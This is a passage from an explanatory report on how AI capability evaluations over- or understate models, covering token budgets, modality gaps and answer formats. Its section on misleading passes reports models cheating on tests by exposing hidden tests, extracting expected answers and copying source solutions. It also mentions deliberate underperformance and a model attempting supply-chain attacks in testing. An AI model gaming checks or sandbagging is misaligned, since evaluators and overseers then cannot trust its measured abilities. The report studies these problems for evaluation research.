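The clearest recent figures concern the token budget, which is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) an agent may use in one attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, let models use far more than the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these as tasks the models couldn't do, and would have saved little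 money, since runs with the larger limit cost about $10 on average.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. There are 4.6 doublings between those two budgets, so each adds about 5.4 percentage points, and the model would succeed 17.5% of the time with 10 million tokens. A developer with a 20% threshold would rule out the capability in this model if it tested with 2 million or 10 million tokens, but not with 50 million.

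A tight token budget is a separate problem from input and output failures. It works like a time limit in an examination, which lowers everybody's score but hurts slow, methodical candidates most. In these tests, newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. A limit that did little harm to last year's model may therefore hide much of what this year's model can do, and comparing the two at the old limit will understate the progress between them.

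A broader study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. Success rates rose by up to 25% with more computing, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and newer models again benefited most. AISI notes that results from METR suggest the effect may not hold for all software tasks. In a note on metrics, METR (2026) accepts a plain score when extra spending barely changes it, but wants the measure to account for spending when the returns are high.

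Readers can only allow for such limits if evaluators report them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined academic papers that evaluate language models. Of the full texts covering models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. They point out that nine independent settings that each preserve 95% of a model's performance together preserve 63%. Another of their examples leaves only 12%, but four of its steps change the model as well as the setting, so the loss can't all be attributed to elicitation.

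### When a pass is the misleading result

An agent can also pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. METR (2026) met this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of scaffold. In some runs the model exploited bugs to expose hidden tests, and in another it extracted code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time, depended on how METR treated the cheating.

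| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures robust. Part of the difficulty is that, according to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are as long as 16 hours, so a few disputed runs can change the estimate substantially.

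When a model cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting such runs as failures therefore risks the same mistake as treating a formatting error as a missing ability. In a hacking test, a model that breaks into the grading software has failed the exercise but has also demonstrated a fair amount of the skill being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

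Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for inflated scores more widely in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, auditing 2,385 traces (records of what an agent did and how it scored) from 15 benchmarks. They counted a trace as a problem only if it showed both that the test had an open shortcut or faulty marking and that the result earned undeserved credit. A language model made the first judgement, and the researchers checked its references against the records. On 53 traces labelled by hand, the model caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones.

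The share of traces with such a problem ranged from 0% to 67%, depending on the benchmark. This range can mislead because, for five of the benchmarks, Shao and colleagues examined only traces that already looked suspicious, and four of the five suites with no problems were internal. The 67% comes from Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific problems, and covers only attempts that passed. The two models tested made 960 attempts and passed 494, of which 331 had a problem, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. Counting those 331 as failures would cut the pass rate from 51% to 17%. That correction is probably too severe, since an agent that copied a solution might have been able to work it out.

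Some shortcuts are much harder to spot than copying. In one test, agents had to work out which variables in a data set caused which others. The software happened to list causes before their effects, and a method that exploited this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. In another case, the marking software gave full credit to an empty submission.

Shao and colleagues argue that a score supports a claim of capability only if the capability is necessary for success. A claim that rules a capability out needs the converse, that the capability is sufficient for success. Otherwise a model could have the capability and still fail. A benchmark can violate both conditions. Shao and colleagues' audit looks for undeserved credit, so it would miss violations of the second condition, such as marking software rejecting a correct answer. To catch both errors, evaluators have to read failed runs as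 well as successful ones.

### What evaluators still rule out

Developers use rule-out claims in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system poses an acceptable risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that such a case typically argues that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Only the first argument needs a rule-out claim, and a developer that can't make that argument has to rely on the others.

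A developer's safety framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, usually specifies which safeguards each level of capability requires. Stelling and colleagues compared 12 of these frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, outsiders can't tell how sure a developer should be before it rules out a capability.

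Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach Critical, the top level for cybersecurity, in either of two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. An evaluator has to exclude both to rule out the Critical level.

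OpenAI still made a narrow claim of inability for GPT-5.6, released in mid-2026. Its system card, the report that a developer publishes about a model, says that the strongest versions could find flaws and pieces of an attack but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target unaided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the same model found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems. Irregular tested it without its cyber safeguards, so refusals were less likely to hide what it could do.

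METR also did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. Since METR trusted none of its own time-horizon estimates, it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Such evidence doesn't depend on any one test's format, but it is reliable only if the next model does not depart sharply from the trend.

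The default changed with GPT-6 Astra. While the model's assessment was still under way, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level and scaled up its safeguard testing to match, without waiting for proof of the capability. By release, OpenAI had placed the model at that level, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. METR takes the same approach in its example protocol.

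This caution has a drawback. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but that they can also get in the way of people with harmless aims. A model may also underperform deliberately, which is another reason not to base a decision about safeguards on failed tests alone.

Irregular's scores for the two models contain a pattern that METR's guidelines would flag. On a set of hacking challenges called FrontierCyber, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

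| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success rates should fall as tasks get harder, and low scores on easy tasks may be a sign of poor elicitation. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally badly on the first three difficulty levels. The difficulty labels may reflect what people find hard, or the differences between levels may be due to chance. Something other than difficulty may also have been stopping the model, and finding out what would require reading the records of its failed runs.

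On a different Irregular suite, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier solved all 22 medium and hard challenges. If these were the same challenges, the stronger model failed two that the weaker one had solved. That would not be enough to conclude that the stronger model lacked the skill.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

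GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the other run. This was a clear spurious failure, so recording it as a failed attack would have been wrong.

These successes need the same scrutiny as failures. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against an alert defender. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and if it had the same head start, the head start alone is unlikely to explain the Astra models' success.

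GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. The other two models' success shows that the simulation could be beaten and that the scoring could register a successful attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol may still have had trouble with the scaffold or the commands, just as a patient may be unable to read a card that a healthy person can read. A record of partial progress would help, because a model that always stops at the same step with a badly formed command needs a different diagnosis from one that runs out of ideas at a different place each time. When Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier and easier AI Security Institute (AISI) network, in 3 of 10 attempts, the institute also reported that it got through an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

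A model can fail every attempt in a test and still be dangerously capable. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 54% chance of failing 12 times in a row (0.95^12). An attacker who made 60 independent attempts with that model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

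## AI models given the same problems as text, images and speech

A clinician who suspects that a patient can't read a sum will read it aloud. AI evaluators can similarly test multimodal models, which accept images or sound as well as text, by presenting a written question as an image of the words or as synthesised speech. Researchers call the resulting difference in scores the modality gap. A large gap in a patient usually points to a damaged input channel, but in a model it can also arise because the question was converted badly or because its form changed how much working the model did before answering.

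### What the conversion can spoil

OpenAI tested GPT-4o, a model that takes in and produces speech, with spoken versions of existing written tests. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company converted the questions with its own speech synthesiser, Voice Engine, and in most cases scored only the words of the model's replies. Some questions are hard to convert. A listener who hears "one over x plus two" can't tell 1/x + 2 from 1/(x + 2), and code loses the spacing and symbols that give it structure. OpenAI therefore left out subjects with heavy mathematical or scientific notation. It also warned that the synthesiser might be responsible for some of the model's apparent mistakes.

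Synthetic speech may also be easier to follow than real speech, which comes with background noise and other people talking. OpenAI checked the effect of accents by comparing three of its standard voices with 27 voices from speakers in many countries, on four tests of knowledge and common sense. Scores were slightly but not significantly lower with the more varied voices. This comparison doesn't measure how much GPT-4o's scores fell when questions were spoken instead of written.

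The form of a question could also affect whether a model refuses to answer it. When OpenAI ran its safety tests in both text and speech, GPT-4o avoided unsafe replies in 95% of text cases and 93% of speech cases, and avoided needless refusals in 81% and 82%, respectively. Refusals are therefore unlikely to create a large gap between this model's text and speech scores. However, most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities used text and images, not speech.

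Images preserve symbols and spacing, but the evaluator has to choose a font, a size and a layout. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) presented test questions as black text on a white background and then varied the style. Changing the font alone shifted accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. Most models' accuracy held up at half the original resolution but fell sharply below that.

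Images of real documents gave different results. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 77% from images of the pages and 52% from text. On questions about Wikipedia articles, it scored 72% from screenshots and 98% from text. These pairs are less closely matched than the drawn questions, because a screenshot may show more than the passage in the text version. But when Sun and colleagues redrew the same material on a plain canvas, accuracy was lower than with the real pages. They suggest this is because models have seen many real documents in training and few artificial ones. The style of image can therefore change the size of the gap between text and image scores, or even reverse it.

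### Models that copy a problem correctly and then fail it

Evaluators can check that an image is legible by asking the model to copy out the words. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, also asked the model to solve the problem from its own copy. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in three versions: the original text, an image of the text, and the model's transcription of the image.

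| Model | Original text | Own transcription | Image | Problems copied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 96.7% |

All four models did about as well from their own transcriptions of the images as from the original text. The images must have been legible enough, since the transcriptions came entirely from them. But when the models answered directly from the images, they scored 7.2 points lower on average.

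Lau and colleagues also report that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to images were on problems it had copied correctly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model copied 97% of all the problems correctly, so most of its errors would fall among those whatever the cause. It failed 11 of the 16 problems it had miscopied (69%) and 133 of the 484 it had copied correctly (27%), which suggests that misreading hurts accuracy but is rare. The model also fails about a quarter of the problems when they are given as text, so most of those 133 errors probably have nothing to do with the image. The difference between the transcription and image columns is much better evidence.

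A model might still copy a problem perfectly on request but take it in less accurately while solving it, just as G.O.D. could name digits but misread them when he had to add. Lau and colleagues' worked examples suggest that such misreading is not the whole explanation. In one, Qwen3-VL-8B had to count the pairs of whole numbers a and b for which a² + b² is at most 25. Working from the image, it restated the condition correctly, then miscounted and answered 63. From the text, it counted correctly and got 81. In another, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to find what power of 4 equals 8. It worked out 3/2 from the image but gave its final answer as 4 to the power 3/2, which is closer to an output failure.

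A few examples can't show how common each kind of error is. To measure this, an evaluator could have the model restate every problem while solving it, as Cohen and Dehaene did with their patients, and check whether each wrong answer would be correct for the restated problem.

### Short answers to images

Sun and colleagues tested seven models on seven sets of questions and found much larger gaps, with a simpler reason for some of them. The next table shows the results for five of the models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

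| Model | Text | Image | Own transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 55.1% |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when it was given the problems as images instead of text, and regained them all when it worked from its own transcription of the images. Across the tests, its answers averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images. A model can state an answer in 32 characters but has little room to show its working, and models of this kind make more mistakes when they skip the steps.

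Sun and colleagues also sorted 4,195 wrong answers by cause. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on text and 16.7% of those on images, while the share due to missing knowledge hardly changed. They conclude that image input suppresses reasoning and leaves knowledge intact. But knowledge errors can become more frequent while their share of all errors stays the same. If a model gets 10 questions in 100 wrong as text and 30 wrong as images, and missing knowledge causes 30% of the errors each time, knowledge errors rise from 3 to 9. The larger share of calculation errors may also partly reflect which questions the models failed, since the gaps between text and images were largest on GSM8K, where most errors are calculation errors.

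A training experiment gives stronger support for their explanation. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to reproduce its own correct solutions to written problems when it received the same problems as images. They changed only the part of the model that handles language, not the part that processes images. Its score on GSM8K images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. The image-processing part must therefore already have been passing on enough information to solve most of the problems.

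The table also shows that a text score can understate what a model can do. Pixtral-12B solved 3.8% of the problems from the original text and 55.1% from its own transcriptions. A transcription can't contain more of the problem than the original does, so the text score must have badly understated the model's arithmetic. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 19.5% also looks too low, because Lau and colleagues found that it could solve 63.8% of the much harder MATH-500 problems. The model may show no gap on GSM8K only because something lowered its score in both forms.

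Transcription can add errors as well as remove them. GPT-5.2 lost 28 points when it worked from its own transcriptions of the GSM8K problems, though it had no trouble working from the images. On a Python programming test, several models scored zero after transcription. Sun and colleagues think transcription removed the indentation that Python needs.

Scores can even depend on whether the instruction is in the image or given as text. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the GSM8K problems when the whole prompt was an image, but 4.5% when the problem was an image and the instruction was text. An evaluator who tried only the second format might have concluded that the model could not do primary-school arithmetic.

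Lau and colleagues did not find that images shortened answers. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 949 tokens for text problems and 985 for images, and its gap was only 4.7 points. They had told it, in text, to reason step by step, which probably kept it from answering at once. Their problems were also different, so we can't be sure the instruction made the difference. If it did, much of the 63-point gap came from answering without working through the problem, which a line in the prompt could fix, and a smaller gap remains even when the model does work through it. That smaller gap is harder to remove. When Lau and colleagues told the models to describe the image before solving the problem, only Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved by more than a point.

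### Pictures in place of words

In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) made matched items in another way. They took 1,516 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and replaced some of the words with pictures of the things they referred to, such as playing cards or a petrol tank. All 42 models they tested scored lower with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 points, with an average of 19.6. Among nine models they examined more closely, the gap was 13.5 points for questions with one picture and around 20 for questions with more.

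These gaps are a poor measure of how well models read text in images. When Hua and colleagues kept the original text and added blank white images, scores stayed within one point of those for text alone, so the extra image data did almost no harm. When they replaced the pictures with images of the missing words, seven of the nine models lost only 0.4 to 7.0 points compared with text. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 98.0% with text, 97.6% with images of words and 90.3% with pictures, so most of its gap came from trouble working out what the pictures stood for. The exceptions were two of the weaker models. One of them, LLaVA-OV-7B, fell from 71.0% with text to 31.5% with images of words and did about as badly with pictures.

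Some of the pictures may not have conveyed the intended word. When two people chose among four words for each picture they saw, they picked the right one 92% and 89% of the time. If each picture had an independent 10% chance of being misread, about 38% of questions with the average 4.6 pictures (1 − 0.9^4.6) would include at least one misread picture. The rest of the question often makes the meaning clear, and Hua and colleagues kept only questions that another model could still answer from captions of the pictures. Even so, some of the 19.6 points may be due to information lost in the conversion.

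Models trained to reason at length had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. Asking the other models to reason step by step did not reliably reduce their gap. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues, because a model that misidentifies a picture can reason carefully and still get the answer wrong.

### Why easy questions show no gap

Li and Shi (2026), in *Transcribe, Then Reason*, found that models did as well with images of text as with text. They invented facts about things that don't exist, such as the weight of a "Zorblatt device", so that models couldn't answer from memory. They put up to 48 of these facts on a page and asked about one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question correctly, whether the page was given as text or as an image. In a harder version, the models had to find six of the facts and add up the numbers.

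The next table sets some of these results beside those of Lau and colleagues.

| Task | Model | Text | Image | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one fact among 24 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 100% | Li and Shi |
| Solve MATH-500 problems | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 58.3% | Lau and colleagues |
| Find one fact among 48 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | Li and Shi |
| Find six facts and add them | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99% | Li and Shi |
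| Find six facts and add them | Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.5% | 100% | Li and Shi |
| Solve MATH-500 problems | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | Lau and colleagues |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the most useful case because it appears in both studies. It had no gap when it only had to find a fact, but a gap of 5.5 points when it had to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-VL-3B also had no gap in finding facts, but a gap of 11 points on MATH-500. So the studies' results differ at least partly because their tasks differ.

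A model that gets full marks on a task in both forms may still have a weakness that a harder task would reveal. Even the additions were easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If image input makes a slip at each step slightly more likely, its effect on the score also grows with the number of steps. An extra 0.5% chance of a slip per step would lower the score by about 3 percentage points on a problem with six steps and almost 10 on one with twenty.

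Claude Opus 4.7, which Li and Shi tested without its extended reasoning mode, was the only model with room to improve on the additions, and it did better when they were given as images. Its 14 errors on text were small arithmetic slips. Li and Shi tentatively suggest that the image led it to write the numbers down before adding them, which would fit what Sun and colleagues found. The form of the input may affect results mainly by changing how much working the model writes out, and images may increase this in one model and reduce it in another.

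Differences in legibility don't explain the disagreement. The models that Lau and colleagues tested could copy at least 90% of the problems from their images, and did about as well from the copies as from the originals. As a check, Li and Shi included an image with small, blurred text. The two larger models found the right fact in it only 15% of the time when the page held one fact and 25% of the time when it held 48, and they got almost none of the additions right. This shows that the test can detect when a model can't read a page, but it hasn't been shown to detect when a model reads the page and then reasons badly, which is the failure that the other two studies describe.

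The same check matters even more for speech. Li and Shi gave Qwen2.5-Omni, a small open model, 24 invented facts as text and as speech in three synthetic voices. They had the model transcribe the recordings to measure how clear each voice was.

| Form | Recordings transcribed correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Text | – | 96% |
| Robotic voice | 71% | 83% |
| Clearer voice | 88% | 100% |
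| Most natural voice | 96% | 100% |

An evaluator who used only the robotic voice might have concluded that the model understood speech less well than text. However, the drop from 96% to 83% is three questions out of 24, which could easily be chance. The experiment also tested only one small model on recalling single facts, so we don't know whether clear speech would close the gap on multi-step problems. XModBench, a benchmark that Hua and colleagues mention, similarly compares text, images and sound.

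Li and Shi did find large losses when the task was long. In 21 tasks, they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to write thorough reviews of recordings or of papers supplied as page images. The reviews covered 65% of the facts on a checklist, although the model's transcripts contained all but one of the 362 facts missing from the reviews. Writing the review from the transcript, as a separate step, raised coverage to 77%. This helped with ten of the eleven tasks based on recordings but only six of the ten based on papers.

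Giving the model more room to reason helped less than splitting the task into separate steps. For one lecture, the model covered 77% of the facts in a single step, 81% with the largest reasoning budget, and 98% with separate steps. Li and Shi conclude that the model struggles to take in a long source and write a full review in the same response, whatever form the source takes. An evaluator who scored only the first review would still have underestimated what the model could do.

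Images of tables and grids are a separate problem. Li and Shi cite the CrossMath benchmark, on which Qwen3.5-Plus solved 92.8% of arithmetic grids given as text tables and 12.4% of those given as images, even though it could read the symbols. The CrossMath paper attributes the gap to image input in general. Li and Shi think the model has trouble recovering the layout, much as a patient can read every digit of a written sum and still lose track of the columns.

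### The same fact in several forms at once

Clinicians can show a patient a sum while reading it aloud, so that the patient can take it in by sight or hearing. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compose and Fuse*, tried the equivalent with four open models that accept text, images and sound. Given the fact that Bob is curious and the rule that curious people are purple, for example, the models had to choose "Bob is purple" from four options. The rules and questions were always in text, while the fact came as text, a small diagram, speech, or all three at once. Each condition had 1,000 questions.

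| Model | Diagram | Speech | Text | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 79.4% | 75.0% | 95.9% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.3% | 94.4% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 89.4% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 58.8% | 60.2% | 96.6% | 84.1% |
| Average | 81.0% | 79.8% | 96.4% | 90.7% |

On average, the models scored almost 6 points lower with all three forms than with text alone, so they could not simply use whichever form they handled best. Phi-4 lost 12.5 points when the diagram and recording were added to the text, even though these only repeated the information in the text. Models still did better with all three forms than with only the diagram or only the recording.

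Wang and colleagues found that the models could recognise the facts in each form and reason well from text, but had difficulty combining recognition with reasoning and giving each form the right weight. Performance recovered when the models identified the facts in one step and reasoned from them in a second. The extra forms helped when each supplied a different fact that was enough to answer the question. Accuracy then averaged 98.7%, slightly better than with text alone.

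The other studies also suggest that adding an image to text can make a model perform worse. When Lau and colleagues gave their four models both the text and the image of a MATH-500 problem, all four did better than with the image alone but worse than with the text alone. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 50.9% with text, 39.9% with the image and 43.3% with both. For long reviews, Li and Shi found that giving the model the original source along with its transcript raised coverage for three of seven sources and lowered it for three.

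Presenting a problem in several formats at once is a poor default for AI models, although it often works well for patients, because a low score could come from the combination itself. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has an ability at all should present the problem separately as text, as an image and as the model's own transcription.

### How large the gap is in stronger models

The performance gap between text and images of text seems to be smaller in stronger models, but it has not clearly disappeared. Lau and colleagues tested three models from 2026 on MATH-500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

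| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | GPQA Diamond, text | GPQA Diamond, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |

The gaps on the harder questions average 7.5 points, three times those on MATH-500. However, Lau and colleagues limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a graduate-level problem. If the models reached that limit more often when working from images, it would account for part of the gap. Counting the unfinished answers would show whether they did. Sun and colleagues found a gap of only about one point for GPT-5.2 on GPQA Diamond.

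None of these studies tests agents that use tools, and none covers GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, whose hacking tests the previous section described. An agent that works from screenshots must reread the screen after every action, so a gap that hardly matters for a single question could matter a great deal over a long task. Giving the agent the same task through a text interface would show how many of its failures came from the screenshots.

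## When the required answer format hides what an AI model knows

An AI model can lose marks because of the form of its answer as well as the form of the question. Many automatic graders are simple programs that look for one form of answer. The table shows five common format requirements, each with a reply to 27 + 48 that fails even though the arithmetic is correct.

| Required form | Reply | Why the grader gives no mark |
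|---|---|---|
| An exact string | "The answer is 75." | It compares the whole reply with "75" |
| A choice letter | "75", where option C is 75 | It accepts only A, B, C or D |
| Structured data | {"answer": "75"} | It expects a number, and the quotation marks turn 75 into text |
| A tool call | "I would now submit 75." | It counts only answers sent through the submission tool |
| A length limit | Correct working that stops after "7 + 8 = 15, carry 1" | The final answer never appears |

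A human marker would accept the first three replies, and METR would class such failures as spurious. The tool call case is less clear, because an agent that describes an attack without issuing the commands has not carried it out.

Software can prevent some of these failures by letting a model choose only words that fit the required structure. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, say that this method reliably produces valid output and often helps the programs that use it. But they warn that a badly formed reply may be a sign of faulty reasoning, so their system discards such replies instead of repairing them. An evaluator who fixes a format fault should therefore rerun the affected attempts rather than assume they would have succeeded as often as the rest.

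### How much the answer format can change a score

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave small open models 1,200 logic problems. Each listed premises and a proposed conclusion, and the model had to say in one word, YES or NO, whether the conclusion followed. Qwen3-4B got 93.2% right, while the larger Qwen3-8B got 84.8%.

The larger model had not become worse at logic. The grader marked 113 of its replies wrong because they contained neither word, and the model got 93.7% of the others right. Its accuracy could be between 84.8% and about 94%, depending on how many of those 113 replies would have been correct in the required format. When Villuri and colleagues instead counted whichever of the two words had the higher probability as the answer, the larger model scored 94.3% and the smaller one 92.3%.

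The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES to every problem and so was right exactly 50% of the time. A language model gives every possible next word a score before producing one, and here YES always scored higher than NO. But when one valid and one invalid conclusion were paired at random, the gap between YES and NO was larger for the valid one 89% of the time. When Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as YES only if the gap exceeded a cutoff, accuracy rose to 81.0%. They set the cutoff using different problems from the ones they tested it on.

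An evaluator can get a similar improvement without seeing the scores. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, and letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised it to 90.2%. The extra gain from reasoning is consistent with the earlier results on short answers to images. Millière and Rathkopf also list too little room to reason as one of the things that can hide a model's competence.

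Villuri and colleagues also tested arbitrary labels, telling the models to answer B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't. With one ordering of the options, Qwen3-4B got the letters almost perfectly backwards. The valid conclusion had a larger lead for B than the invalid one in only 3% of pairs. As with the effort tests for patients, a result so far below chance is evidence that the model could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

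In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied similar effects in 13 older open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical and had it reply 1 or 2. They also checked, without asking the question, which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. A model that gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied" has picked up the rule, even if it can't follow a question about grammar. Models generally scored higher when the researchers compared probabilities than when they asked the question.

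The advantage tended to shrink as models grew, and it also shrank over the course of training in one model that Hu and Frank tracked. One family of models, Pythia, hardly showed the pattern. None of the 13 models had been trained to follow instructions, so the advantage is probably smaller in chat models. Qwen3-4B, which has had that training, did about as well when it answered as when its probabilities were read. But Qwen3-8B's missing answers suggest that larger models can still have output problems. Both studies needed the models' probabilities and used open models, so we can't tell from them how large these effects are in GPT-6.2 Astra.

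### Facts that a model has stored but seldom states

*Structured but Silent* (2026) describes writing an answer as a lossy channel that can distort or drop information the model holds internally. To measure this loss for facts, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing.

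The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell right answers from wrong ones. They trained it on separate questions so it could not simply learn the answers. They measured knowledge as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer ranked higher. On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best method based on the model's output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

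One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Its output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of eight pairs, while the probe ranked it higher in all eight.

In 9% of the questions (7.2% by a stricter count), the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Repeating a question may therefore fail to elicit a fact the model has stored. Such a fact is of little use to an attacker unless someone can elicit it, but a different prompt or further training might do so.

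Probes can also mislead. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. In their YES-or-NO task, most of the apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output probabilities. For Qwen3-8B, the probe ranked 98.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues still found a large gap between their probe and the output probabilities, but their task involved recalling obscure facts, which is different from checking a conclusion.

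In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for facts that much stronger models had stored but did not state, without reading the models' internal activity. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the text leading up to that fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they removed the text and asked four questions, two about where Oasis first played and two about which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

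GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first, and 11–12% with reasoning. Recall failures also made up more than 70% of the newer GPT-5.2's errors.

The definitions may account for part of this gap. A model had to pass only one of the two storage tests to count as having stored a fact, but all four recall questions to count as recalling it. A model that passed each one independently 93% of the time would seem to have stored 99.5% of the facts (1 − 0.07²) and to recall only 75% (0.93⁴), even with equally hard questions. Answers about the same fact are unlikely to be independent, so the gap created by the definitions should be smaller. The definitions also don't explain why reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models had failed to recall, but no more than about 20% of the facts they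 hadn't stored. The gap between storage and recall thus persists in recent models, though it is much smaller when they can reason before answering.

### Puzzles with very long answers

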